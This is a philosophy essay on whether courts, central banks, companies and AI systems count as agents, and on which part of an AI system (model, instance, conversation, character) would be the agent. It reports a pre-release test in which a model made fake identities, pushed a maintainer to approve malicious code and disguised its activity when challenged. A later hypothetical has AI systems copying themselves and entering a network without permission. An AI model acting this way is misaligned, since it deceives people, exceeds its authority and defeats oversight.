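**Unity.** Courts and central banks both act in a unified way. A court gives one judgment and a central bank sets one policy rate, so neither is likely to issue incompatible orders. How unified their reasons are depends on their design. A court's reasons are more unified if its judges must agree on the grounds of a decision, and a central bank's are more unified if its members vote on the basis of a common forecast. A court that allows plurality decisions occasionally gives a judgment without agreed grounds, whereas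 a bank whose members vote on private forecasts could set a rate without shared reasons at most meetings. Courts are better placed to meet Rovane's stricter requirement, that an agent try to fit all its commitments together, because lawyers will confront them with their earlier decisions.

**Continuity.** Design makes less difference here. Judges and governors leave, but their offices, powers and unfinished business pass to other people. At the Federal Reserve, the eleven regional bank presidents outside New York take turns voting on a fixed schedule, with four having a vote at any one time. A court carries forward its precedents, while a central bank keeps its inflation target, economic models and large staff but is under less pressure to stay consistent with what it did ten years ago.

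**Embodiment.** Neither courts nor central banks have a living or physically connected body, so an author who requires one will reject both. They come somewhat closer to meeting the requirement of a boundary that they maintain themselves. Courts rule on the limits of their own jurisdiction, and the US Supreme Court chooses most of the appeals it hears. But courts must wait for someone to bring a case, and they depend on legislatures for money. The Federal Reserve covers its costs from its own income and can act on its own initiative. Politicians usually choose the leading members of both institutions. The enactive theorists' requirement that an agent have norms of its own is even harder for them to meet. The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, and the Bank does not raise interest rates in order to survive.

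**A single stream.** A judges' conference or a rate-setting meeting is a central exchange of the kind global workspace theory describes. But List argues that such groups are too loosely integrated to feel much, and his argument applies to courts and central banks whether their members publish a single opinion or separate ones.

On the functional account, which requires fewer than all four conditions, the central bank is the clearer agent. It has a numerical goal, a forecast and a means of acting, and it can observe inflation and adjust. In February 2026 the Bank of England expected to cut its rate. By July, as ActionForex's *BoE Split Widens as Policymakers Debate When—Not Whether—to Fight Inflation* reports, all nine members thought that energy prices had increased the risk of inflation, though only three wanted to raise the rate at once. In November the committee voted 8–1 to raise it to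 4 per cent, as Popowicz (2026) reports in *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*. These events can also be described as the decisions of nine people, although energy prices mattered to them because of a target that belonged to their office.

A court's goals are harder to identify. It has findings that function as beliefs, and it acts on them, but it seldom learns whether a ruling had the effect its judges hoped for, and it can't revise the ruling until another case arrives. Its goal may be only to decide the cases before it according to law. That is enough for List's definition, since a court would decide differently if its findings were different. Courts do better by the standard of philosophers who think an agent with a mind must be able to take on commitments and answer for them. If a court publishes agreed reasons, people who never met its judges can hold it to them years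 later. They have much less to hold it to if it publishes only a result, or a result with three incompatible explanations.

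## The argument that AI systems are agents if corporations are

On the functional account, a central bank is an agent because it has a forecast, a target, and control over an interest rate. A self-driving taxi similarly has a map of the traffic around it, a destination, and control over its wheels. If a burst pipe blocks one street, it takes another. Someone who accepts this account of the bank needs a reason not to call the taxi an agent too.

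### One set of conditions for people, companies and machines

List developed this comparison in 2021. The core of his argument is short:

1. Anything is an agent if it has states that function as beliefs and goals and it acts on them, whatever it is made of.
2. Some AI systems meet these conditions.
3. Those AI systems are therefore agents.

Companies help to defend the argument's first premise, although the argument doesn't mention them. If a company has goals, then a thing can have goals without being alive and having a brain. But this shows only that an AI system could be an agent. A company's agency is not evidence that any particular program has beliefs or goals, so the second premise needs separate support.

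List treats group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Rohit Parikh used the term "social software" for procedures such as voting, because people carry out their steps much as a computer carries out a program. In List's terms, the bicycle company's rule for adopting forecasts runs on social hardware (employees), while the taxi's rule for choosing a route runs on electronic hardware (microchips). He expects the boundary between the two to blur as organisations hand more of their procedures to machines.

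In 1992 the legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could be a legal person, for example by serving as a trustee, and later writers on the question have often used the company as their model. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, instead applied a definition from AI to corporations. He took the definition of an agent from a leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and concluded that corporations are artificial intelligent agents with which people already share the world.

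The closest forerunner of List's argument is *Artificial agents among us* (Laukyte 2017), which starts from List and Pettit's conditions and argues that artificial agents that meet them should have rights similar to those of group agents. But Laukyte requires less of a machine than List does. In her view, we only need to be able to explain its behavior as if it were rational. A thermostat that is set to 25 degrees, registers 15 and cools the room to 10 fails this test. A working thermostat passes, although Laukyte doesn't think it wants anything. A deflationist could accept all of this, since one can talk as if something were an agent without believing that it is. List's conclusion is stronger because he requires the beliefs and goals to be real.

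List (2021) supported the second premise mainly by pointing out that researchers routinely view robots and AI systems as agents. Wong (2025) objects to this kind of reasoning, finding that writers give ethical and practical reasons for treating artificial systems as agents but assume that such systems can act. The objection is fair, since computer scientists may use "agent" merely for convenience. Evidence of agency has to come from what the systems do and, where possible, from what happens inside them.

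### Turing's test and Dennett's

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that we replace the question "Can machines think?" with whether a computer could do well in an imitation game. In the game, someone exchanges written messages with the computer and tries to tell it from a person. List compares this with Dennett's test of whether the intentional stance helps us explain and predict a system. He expects the two tests to agree in most cases if the game tests the right abilities. For a self-driving car, the game might be to drive through heavy traffic so that an observer can't tell whether a person is at the wheel.

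The two tests can give different results for a language model that only talks. Its developers trained it on human writing, so it may produce "I'd rather take the earlier train" because people often write such sentences, whether or not it has any preference about trains. Likewise, the supermarket's invented residents' association can sound like a group of residents without being an agent. List can accept this, since for him success in either test is only evidence of agency. The evidence is better when a system has to do something that requires more than sounding right, such as getting a passenger to the station.

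### Made of people or made by people

List accepts that companies and AI systems relate differently to human beings. People constitute a group agent, so its attitudes supervene on theirs, but they usually only cause an AI system to exist and run, by designing it and switching it on.

This difference matters because List and Pettit relied on their impossibility theorem to show that a group's attitudes need not simply repeat its members'. List admits that he has no such theorem for AI, which might seem to make it easier to reduce an AI system's agency to that of its makers. He replies that the worry about reduction arises only when facts about people fix the facts about the agent. They don't fix the facts about an AI system, so he thinks no theorem is needed. He compares the designers to parents, who help shape their daughter but are not the ones acting when she buys a house as an adult.

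The reply seems right, because the bicycle company would stop ordering tyres if all its employees left, but the taxi could still brake for a pedestrian the morning after all the engineers who built it left. So if the taxi is an agent at all, its agency is more clearly its own than the company's is.

But the same difference makes it harder to show that the taxi is an agent at all. The bicycle company's forecast is about sales partly because the planners and managers who read it understand the word "sales". Kuipers thinks that most of a corporation's knowledge is in its members' minds and skills, not its files. Laukyte points out that List and Pettit rely on a group's members to explain how it can make moral judgments, and that this explanation isn't available for AI. An AI system's internal states have to represent the world without any members to interpret them. Human brains do this, so it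 is possible, but the example of companies doesn't show that machines can.

The line between constituting and causing is also less clear for some systems. If the user of an AI assistant chooses every goal and approves every step, the assistant resembles the company whose founder telephones a clerk with each order. The user's beliefs and goals then explain most of what the assistant does. List sets aside hybrid cases such as drones with remote human pilots, and his argument is strongest for systems that work unsupervised.

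### Do language models have beliefs?

People who deny that language models have beliefs usually argue that the models contradict themselves. A model may tell one user that a bridge opened in 1932 and another that it opened in 1937. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" because the models put words together according to statistical patterns. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) lists findings that some models took contradictory actions when researchers described the same problem in different ways, that some models' actions didn't match their stated beliefs, and that some models' probabilities broke the rules of probability theory.

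It is also hard to tell which of two contradictory statements a model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares models with animals. We can be fairly sure that a dog wants food, so if it creeps towards an unattended plate, we can infer that it believes the plate has food on it. We know much less about what a model wants, if it wants anything, so we have to guess its goals and beliefs at the same time. When a model only converses, we also have no separate actions to compare with what it says.

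List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, answers the objection that AI systems merely parrot text with an argument from Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Developers may train a model only to predict the next piece of text, but an accurate representation of the world could help it do that, so training might produce one as a by-product. Similarly, someone who only wants to get from Prague to Toronto will form beliefs about airports. Whether a given model has such a representation is largely an empirical question.

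Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for such a map in 2023. They found that they could read the approximate locations of places and the dates of events from a model's internal activity. These representations stayed much the same when the wording of the prompt changed, and some individual artificial neurons tracked space or time. This counts against the idea that the model produces words without representing anything they describe. It isn't enough to show that the model has beliefs, because the model must also use its map to decide what to do, as the bicycle company uses its forecast.

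Tests that connect what models say with what they choose are therefore more informative. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* uses decision problems to work out what should follow if a model really holds a belief. It finds that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of their beliefs, especially for highly capable models. The paper acknowledges that decision problems are only a small part of what people use models for, but the result suggests that the older complaints about incoherence may apply less to the strongest models.

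Companies contradict themselves too, and people's choices change with the wording of a question, so demanding more consistency from a model would be unfair. But a company's managers can find a conflict between two departments and settle it, whereas a model that detects its mistake in one conversation may repeat it in the next. Whether this matters depends on whether the agent is the whole model or only what runs in one conversation.

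### How hard a model tries

The best way to test for goals would be to find out whether a system uses its abilities to achieve them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this separately from how able a model is. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's abilities − random result)

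Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has to build a tower from two blocks. Choosing the blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and the model could average 17.4 cm if it measured the blocks as accurately as it can. If its towers average 16.8 cm, it has gained 1.8 cm over chance out of a possible 2.4 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. Because the score is relative to the model's own ability, a clumsy model can score 1 by doing as well as it can, even if a much more capable model scores 0.5 because it doesn't use its full ability.

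Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models worked in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. There were four main tasks:

- measure the blocks and build the tallest possible two-block tower
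- given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible
- build those two towers, with a 20 per cent chance that any action would go wrong and a 20 per cent chance that a passage from Wikipedia would interrupt
- do all of this without being told the heights

Each model attempted each task 30 times with each number of blocks. To estimate what it was capable of, the researchers also tested it on parts of the task separately, such as measuring a single block, and ran 10,000 simulations of how well it would do if it performed equally well on every part.

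No model was clearly fully goal-directed on the first and last tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest and may have been. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger job, and most then built worse towers than they could have. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when the researchers told it to "really go for it", though still well below its estimated ability, and did worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter.

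These results are better evidence for goals than they may seem, since people often measure a shelf once when they know they should measure it twice, and we don't conclude that they have no goals. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that how fully a model pursues a goal is a fairly stable feature of it. But the study covered one simple environment and had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, because they often invented the environment's responses. It also measured only how well models pursued the goal in the instructions, and a model trained to be brief may stop measuring because it is pursuing brevity instead.

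A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), changed an agent's surroundings without making its task harder, and found that it still pursued its goal. The agent also coped with tasks that required it to achieve one thing before another. But it was influenced by irrelevant features that looked like goals, much as a shopper can be distracted by things they didn't set out to buy.

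The objection that a goal in a prompt belongs to the person who typed it would also apply to the Bank of England, which makes its own decisions about how to pursue an inflation target it didn't choose. The objection is stronger against the claim that a model has a character of its own. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that if a model's character is more than superficial role-play, it must consist in values and preferences that stay stable across situations and over time. An entity could meet List's conditions during a single task without having such stable values and preferences.

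### From talking to acting

Many AI systems in 2026 take actions as well as converse. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on its pre-release testing of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. During a cybersecurity test, the model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged the model, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless.

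A natural explanation is that the model wanted the code approved and expected the maintainer to refuse if the danger was obvious. This explanation predicts that the model would have tried something else if the maintainer had ignored the fake identities. Fourie treats the incident as anecdotal evidence, and the model might partly have been reproducing methods it found in accounts of earlier attacks. But it could still have been using those methods to pursue a goal.

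The objection that the model only carried out calculations could be made in a similar form about a brain. On List's account, the cause of an action is the state that makes a difference to it. When a committee member raises her arm to vote yes, her intention is the cause if she wouldn't have raised it without that intention, and would have raised it with the same intention in similar circumstances, even if a few of her neurons had fired differently.

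This is easier to test on an AI system than on a company. Researchers can run the same model many times from the same starting point, change only its goal or its information, and see whether its actions change accordingly. They can't rerun the bicycle company's year with a different profit target. On present evidence, systems that plan and use tools over many steps seem to meet List's conditions while they work on a task, about as clearly as some companies do. There is weaker evidence that they have beliefs that persist between conversations, or goals that they would keep regardless of what a user asked.

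### Is agency a property of a system at all?

All the tests so far look for agency in the system itself. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, think this is a mistake. They draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that people attribute agency to one another in particular situations, and that it depends on who is accountable for what. They distinguish flexibility, which includes controlling one's behaviour and anticipating how others will react, from accountability, which includes being open to praise or blame and having rights and duties. They examined six well-known definitions of agents from 1990s AI research and found that all six included some element of flexibility, but only one included any element of accountability.

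They also point out that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that their products are agents, since they can then blame the products when something goes wrong. Air Canada did something similar when it suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. This incentive is a good reason to be suspicious of advertisements for "agentic" AI, but it doesn't show that the products aren't agents.

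On their view, the comparison between companies and AI could fail regardless of beliefs and goals, because the law has long held companies responsible for what they do but doesn't yet hold AI systems responsible for anything. But if agency depended entirely on how people treat a thing, a new law could turn a chatbot into an agent without changing how it works. It seems better to say that the law would only make the chatbot accountable. Researchers can study whether anything in the chatbot functions as a goal without deciding whom to blame for what it does.

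### What hangs on the answer

Fourie separates some of these questions by classifying agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. Corporations are conventionally treated as legal agents, but whether they are moral agents is contested. Fourie calls both claims controversial for individual AI systems. Under this scheme, a court could treat an AI system as a legal agent without deciding that it is a moral one. The scheme has no category for something that has beliefs and goals but is neither a legal nor a moral agent, and the evidence so far could establish at most that language models have beliefs and goals.

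The main practical issue is who should answer for harm. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible could have closed this gap in responsibility, and that AI systems may create similar gaps even when their makers and users have been careful. He would allow AI systems in high-stakes settings only if they can make and act on moral judgments, or if someone else has agreed to accept liability. He also thinks that some AI systems might qualify for limited legal rights, as companies do.

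In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson (2026) distinguishes agency from legal and moral agency, and asks how much of each we can attribute to AI. In 2017 she, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against making AI systems legal persons, because it would be hard to hold them to account when they violated people's rights. The comparison with companies supports their concern. A fine can change what a company does because its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. An AI system has no owners or managers inside it, so a fine would affect its conduct only if its designers had made it respond to fines, or if the people who run it had to pay.

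Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 against holding either robots or collective agents morally responsible. Their argument about robots relies on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that responsibility depends partly on how someone came to have their values. Suppose a hypnotist gives a kind man cruel values overnight, and he can't get rid of them. Mele would not hold him responsible for acting on them. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is always in a similar position because engineers gave it its values, so it isn't responsible even if it has every ability that a responsible person has. One can reply that a robot able to examine and change its values would be more like someone who has outgrown a strict upbringing than like the hypnotised man. But even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right, the hypnotised man still has beliefs and goals and acts on them, so their argument doesn't show that robots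 or companies are not agents.

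## Which part of an AI system would be the agent

Someone convinced that an AI system has beliefs and goals may still be unable to say which part of it has them. We can identify a person by their one body and one memory, and a company by its entry in a register, but a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude involves several things that begin and end at different times.

### One model and many copies

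Suppose Anna is choosing between two flats, one near the station and one by the canal, and asks a chat assistant for help. The service works roughly like this:

1. Long before Anna writes, a developer trains a network, which is a huge set of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Her conversation won't change those numbers.
2. The company loads copies of the network onto groups of computer chips in several data centres. Each copy handles many people's messages at once.
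3. When Anna sends a message, the service adds it to the developer's standing instructions and everything she and the assistant have written so far. It sends all this text to a copy with spare capacity.
4. The copy calculates how probable each possible next fragment of text is. The service picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.
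5. The service stores the reply. Anna's next message may go to a different copy in another city, which receives the stored text and continues from there.

The new copy needs only the text from the old one. Services often save intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them, but the new copy can redo them from the text.

When Anna talks about "the AI", she could therefore mean any of four things:

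| Anna's remark | What she is talking about |
|---|---|
| "The AI learned French from websites." | The model, which is the trained network |
| "The AI crashed in the middle of a sentence." | An instance, which is one running copy of the model |
| "The AI knows that I work nights." | A conversation, which is one continuing exchange with its stored text |
| "The AI is always so polite." | A character, which is the persona that speaks in the conversation |

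A conversation may pass through ten instances of a model, each of which may work on hundreds of conversations in a minute. The same model can produce a polite assistant or a pirate character, and a developer can give a new model its predecessor's name and manner.

### A virtual entity with a memory

The philosopher David Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who believe that a new being has emerged from their long exchanges with a language model. Chalmers (2026) argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that these people are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He calls this entity a quasi-agent, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

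Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's definition of a quasi-belief. A system has a quasi-belief that the canal flat is quieter if we can interpret it, from its behaviour, as believing so. Interpretationists define belief itself this way. Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" so that he can describe language models without deciding whether interpretationism is true. He admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has them too.

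Chalmers concludes that Anna is talking to the conversation itself, after ruling out the alternatives. She can't be talking to the model, because a set of numbers does nothing until hardware runs it. She can't be talking to a particular piece of hardware either, because her messages move between machines. He also rules out a "virtual instance", meaning a single run of the model that different machines carry on over time, because the service can switch to another model halfway through and Anna would still seem to be talking to the same interlocutor.

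That leaves what Chalmers calls a thread. A thread is a chain of instances in which the service passes each new instance the previous one's conversational history, including the latest exchange. Each instance counts as part of the thread only while it is working on that conversation. Chalmers compares this with the television series *Severance*, in which an operation gives office workers one set of memories at work and another at home. The worker's body is like the hardware, and each set of memories is like a thread. A thread needn't be unreal just because many machines realise it. Many machines also realise a shopping basket on Amazon's website, and customers still receive the items they put in it.

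Congdon objects that one could alternate between two companies' models from one fragment of text to the next and probably still get a coherent reply. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist only at the level of single fragments. But a thread that switches models at every fragment still meets Chalmers's definition, which requires only that the history be passed on. The example does show that little besides the text has to stay the same from one fragment to the next.

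Another of Congdon's objections is harder to answer. If Anna tells the assistant to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs may reverse at once. If she tells it to output only computer code, little of an interlocutor may remain. The thread continues in both cases, so it seems a thread can outlast the interlocutor. Chalmers could reply that the villain can still access what Anna said about her night shifts, and will use it if she asks about the flats again. Some quasi-beliefs would then survive the change of role, as an actor's beliefs do, but the assistant's apparent values might not.

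### Birch's illusion

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks no single interlocutor is present throughout a conversation with an AI system. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), he calls the impression of a lasting companion the "persisting interlocutor illusion". One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver, the next from Virginia and the next from Texas, and only a written record connects them. He compares this to a patient who sees a different doctor at each appointment, each well informed because the previous doctor passed on a detailed transcript.

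Shanahan (2025) observes that as models improve, even people who understand the mechanics find it harder to resist the feeling that they are dealing with another mind.

Birch also appeals to "mixture of experts" models, which contain many sub-networks and use only some of them at a time. He describes the sub-networks as separately trained and says that a query goes to the most relevant one. But developers usually train them together, and the model selects a few of them for each fragment of text. This selection happens within a single model, so Anna doesn't switch interlocutors when it occurs. Birch's point about separate data centres doesn't depend on how mixture of experts models work.

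A written record is a strong enough connection for some kinds of agent, such as courts. The present justices of the US Supreme Court know its 1949 ruling about Washington's residents mainly from documents. But Birch is asking whether a friend or partner is present, and people want more from a friend than from a court. His conclusion about companions could be right even if a conversation has enough continuity to pursue a goal.

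He also leaves open whether something conscious exists elsewhere in the system, perhaps briefly during each step of processing. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* contrasts the view that each conversation would be a separate subject of welfare with the view that the subject would be the base model. Birch has discussed a version of the second view in which a single conscious actor plays all the characters.

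### Characters as real patterns

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the character's mind emerges in the exchange between the user and the network, as each models the other and adjusts. They reject Birch's assumption that it would have to be inside a network.

The argument relies on Dennett's idea of a real pattern. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail. In the Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid turn on or off according to fixed rules. A small group of cells called a glider moves across the grid, and we can predict where it will go without calculating what every cell does. On this view, beliefs and desires are real if attributing them to something lets us predict its behaviour efficiently, accurately and robustly.

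This standard doesn't give a mind to every character whose behaviour people can predict. Suppose Roberta plays a ruthless queen in Dungeons and Dragons, and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen's next remark from her wish to keep order at court, but he can predict it just as well from Roberta's beliefs about the queen and wish to continue the game. The players' beliefs and wishes also explain what happens when Roberta forgets her role and Callum interrupts to remind her of the rules. Since the players' minds are enough to explain what happens, there is no reason to attribute minds to the queen and the bard as well.

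Keeling and Street then ask who might be playing Anna's assistant, as Roberta plays the queen. One answer is that Anna plays it herself in a solitary game of pretend, like the castaway in the film *Cast Away* who befriends a volleyball called Wilson. If the castaway's brother joined him on the island and they separately predicted what Wilson would "do", nothing about the ball would make their predictions agree. By contrast, if Anna and Ben disagree about whether the assistant will refuse a request, they can settle it by making the request.

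The other answer is that the model is the player. Keeling and Street reject this because several models may contribute to one character, and because early evidence suggests that models' outputs outside ordinary dialogues make little psychological sense. This seems to be the weakest step in their argument. Knowing the model may help Anna predict that several different characters will give the same wrong date for a bridge, much as knowing Roberta helps predict her behavior in all the roles she plays. Keeling and Street could treat the shared error as a fact about how the network works rather than a belief the model holds. Whether that is always the better explanation is an empirical question, and they claim only that their view is plausible if an account like Dennett's is correct.

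They also accept that if a user types only "You are a pirate", the instruction and the model's training may explain the replies without the need for a pirate's mind. They consider a character that a model could produce but never has to be only a potential mind. They take no position on whether any of these characters is conscious.

### What has to carry over

The disagreement depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time. On a physical view, Anna today is the person who moved house in March because she has the same body or brain. On a psychological view, she is that person because their mental states are connected in the right way. John Locke emphasised memory. Derek Parfit allowed other direct connections, such as a lasting belief or an intention later carried out, and required only that the connections form overlapping chains. Anna can therefore be connected to her six-year-old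 self through the years between, even if she has forgotten being six.

If the physical view is right, no interlocutor survives when Anna's conversation moves from one data centre to another. Chalmers favours the psychological view, and Keeling and Street use Parfit's version of it. If Anna tells the assistant off for being condescending, and it apologises more readily an hour later, an earlier event has shaped a later disposition. On the psychological view, it doesn't matter that another machine wrote the apology. Similarly, several men in turn are the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, and the role can continue as long as each new man can take over its dispositions.

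Birch defends the physical view by arguing that a new instance has to reconstruct any beliefs and desires from the text, and that too little carries over for it to count as the same individual. Keeling and Street reply that his two doctors differ in character and training, whereas two copies of a model do not. If the second doctor had exactly the first one's memories and dispositions, it would be much more plausible that the first doctor's mind had continued. They think this may also hold for two different models that are similar enough.

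In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described a guessing game in which a language model answers yes-or-no questions about an object it has supposedly thought of. If the player asks for the answer, rewinds the conversation and asks again, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it never settled on one at the start. Shanahan describes such a system as role-playing a distribution of characters at once. A person who had chosen an object would keep it in mind until the end of the game, even without writing it down.

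This supports Birch's view of intentions that never reach the text. A model that writes private notes before replying could record an object in them, but later replies could use that record only if the service passes the notes on. Information in the text can still guide later behaviour. If the assistant rejects a flat above a bakery because Anna sleeps during the day, her earlier message explains that decision, even though three machines have handled the conversation since.

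### One conversation copied into two

Suppose Anna has exchanged thirty messages with an assistant that can send emails. She copies the conversation, which gives her two branches with identical histories. In each, she asks the assistant to choose a flat and write to the landlord. One branch chooses the flat near the station, the other chooses the one by the canal, and each sends an offer.

They can differ because of the random choice in step 4. The network might give "station" a probability of 60 per cent and "canal" 40 per cent in both branches, and the service might happen to pick a different word in each. The candidates then compare as follows, if "character" means the persona that appears in many conversations:

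| | Unity | Continuity | Embodiment | Single stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Both offers come from it, and nothing reconciles them | Lasts while a copy of the network exists | None | No |
| Instance | May handle both branches without comparing them | Lasts until someone stops it | Runs on connected hardware that people maintain | No |
| Conversation | Consistent within each branch | Lasts as long as its record, but can divide | None | One sequence in each branch |
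| Character | Same manner and values, but no agreed choice of flat | Can last across conversations and models | None | No |

One could say the model has a single, mild preference for the station. But neither landlord received an email expressing that preference, and no procedure reconciles the two offers. To withdraw one offer, as a manager could if two salespeople quoted different prices, the model would need a record that both branches could read.

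In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit compared the puzzle of what counts as one AI system with Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah. Pando has roughly 47,000 trunks, but they are genetically identical and grow from one root system, so a logger might count thousands of trees and a botanist one. A model resembles Pando because many conversations come from the same network. But the grove is more unified than the model, because its roots can carry water between trunks, whereas nothing Anna tells one branch reaches the other unless the service connects them.

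An instance comes closest to having a physically connected body. But its hardware seems irrelevant to Anna's problem, because moving a branch to another machine between messages would leave it with the same information and the same task. Running both branches side by side on the same chips wouldn't make the two offers compatible either.

Each conversation can act consistently after the split. The branch that chose the station can ask about train noise, while the other asks about damp. Congdon describes the interlocutor as the stored text together with the network and the procedure that runs it. The text alone can't send an email. Together, these parts plausibly give each branch a representation of the flats and a goal that guides what it does.

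It is less clear what happened to the conversation Anna started with. Parfit discussed a similar case in which surgeons transplant each half of a person's brain into a different body. Both patients remember the original person's life, but they can't both be that person, because they are two people. Parfit concluded that identity matters less than the connections that survive. David Lewis suggested instead that there had been two people all along, who shared everything until the operation. On Lewis's view, Anna was talking to two interlocutors before she pressed the button. Parfit's answer is easier to accept here, and it lets both branches inherit the task without either being the original. As with a dividing bacterium, the puzzle is no reason to deny that there was an agent before the split.

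Characters, as Keeling and Street understand them, also divide, because each is a pattern that exists in a particular exchange. The persona common to both branches is more like a professional code. Two doctors can follow the same code and recommend different treatments without the code being inconsistent.

No candidate has a living body or a boundary that it maintains itself. If consciousness depends on the physical machinery, as integrated information theory holds, even the conversation's single sequence of steps may be irrelevant to consciousness. On the functional account of agency, a running conversation is the strongest of the four candidates. Engineers could change this by giving all of Anna's conversations a shared memory. If the canal branch could then learn about the other offer and withdraw its own, the two might work as one agent again.

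### How models rate descriptions of themselves

A model can be told which of these things it is. Researchers working on *The Artificial Self* tested whether models accept such descriptions, and *Models differ in identity propensities* reports the results. They gave a model one description of itself in its standing instructions and asked it to rate switching to each of several others. They hid the descriptions' names and varied their order.

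The first experiment used 15 models from six companies and seven descriptions, with ten trials for each combination of model and starting description. Ratings ran from −2 to +2. These are the averages across models, leaving out each description's rating of itself:

| Description offered | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The model is its trained network | +0.59 |
| The model is its character | +0.58 |
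| The network description in different words | +0.58 |
| A professional role | −0.02 |
| Membership of a research programme | −0.81 |
| Rules of behaviour, with little about identity | −0.96 |
| The network description with contradictions added | −1.72 |

The near-identical scores for the network description and its paraphrase suggest the models were responding to meaning rather than wording. The low score for the contradictory version suggests they could detect the contradiction. But *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* extended the work and found that models given an incoherent identity sometimes preferred to keep it, even when offered a coherent one. This tendency was weaker in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

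A second experiment, with 13 models, compared six coherent answers to what the model is: this conversation, the network, all the instances running at once, the whole family of models, the character, or the model together with its tools and memory. A seventh, minimal description said only that it was an AI assistant with a certain name. Models that started with the minimal description chose to switch 84 per cent of the time. From that starting point, 11 of the 13 rated the character description highest, with an average of 4.1 out of 5.

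But when the researchers assigned models any of the six fuller descriptions, the models ranked it first in 75 to 96 per cent of trials and gave it average ratings between 4.49 and 4.96. Even "this conversation", which was unpopular from the neutral starting point, scored 4.95. An exception was GPT-5.2, which never ranked "all the instances" first when assigned that identity.

These ratings don't identify the agent, because a paragraph of instructions can change a model's answer without changing the model, and developers train models in how to talk about themselves. According to the post, several companies' guidelines encourage cautious phrases such as "usefully described as preferences", which may explain why most models favoured that way of describing their agency.

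A self-description could still matter if it changed what a system did. Suppose Anna's two branches both described themselves as parts of one collective. On Rovane's view, they still wouldn't be one agent unless they tried to reconcile their offers. The experiments measured ratings, so they don't show whether any model would try to do this.

### A legal boundary for AI systems

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) approach the problem from a legal perspective. They imagine that in 2030 an assistant offers to speed up a user's home internet connection, and the user accepts. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' systems, and some AI in the group uses a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the plan.

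Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI's action to a human who may have to answer for it, from "thick" identification, which picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. They think the law needs thick identification because owners can't supervise everything their systems do, so penalties must sometimes affect the AI's own ability to reach its goals. Such a penalty won't deter the AI that caused the harm if it falls on a different one.

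One proposal is a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. Like a firm, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The owner would give a managing AI a secure digital certificate, and that AI could pass limited permissions to others. Without the certificate, no AI's action would legally count as the A-corp's.

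Incorporation already does part of this job for the bicycle company. A customer can look up whom to sue in the register, and the company's property is available to pay the damages. The company can rely on ordinary ways of telling people apart to identify who speaks for it. When Maria announces a price rise, dealers can recognise her and check that she is the press officer. An AI system has no face or passport, and a copy can claim the same name, so the certificate would have to identify the system instead.

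Arbel and colleagues also expect registering an A-corp to help create a coherent agent where none existed, which incorporation doesn't do for a firm. The bicycle company's owners could have had a factory, a forecast and a profit target before they registered it. AI systems need money and computing power to pursue almost any long-term goal, and A-corps would hold these resources. A managing AI would therefore have a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps run by systems with conflicting goals would waste their resources and fail, so those that survived would tend to be unified.

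If this worked, A-corps would come closer than chat assistants to the enactive conditions for agency. They would have to earn what they needed to keep running, and they would guard the boundary between systems that may act for them and systems that may not. But it would be the A-corp that met the conditions, not the model or any one conversation.

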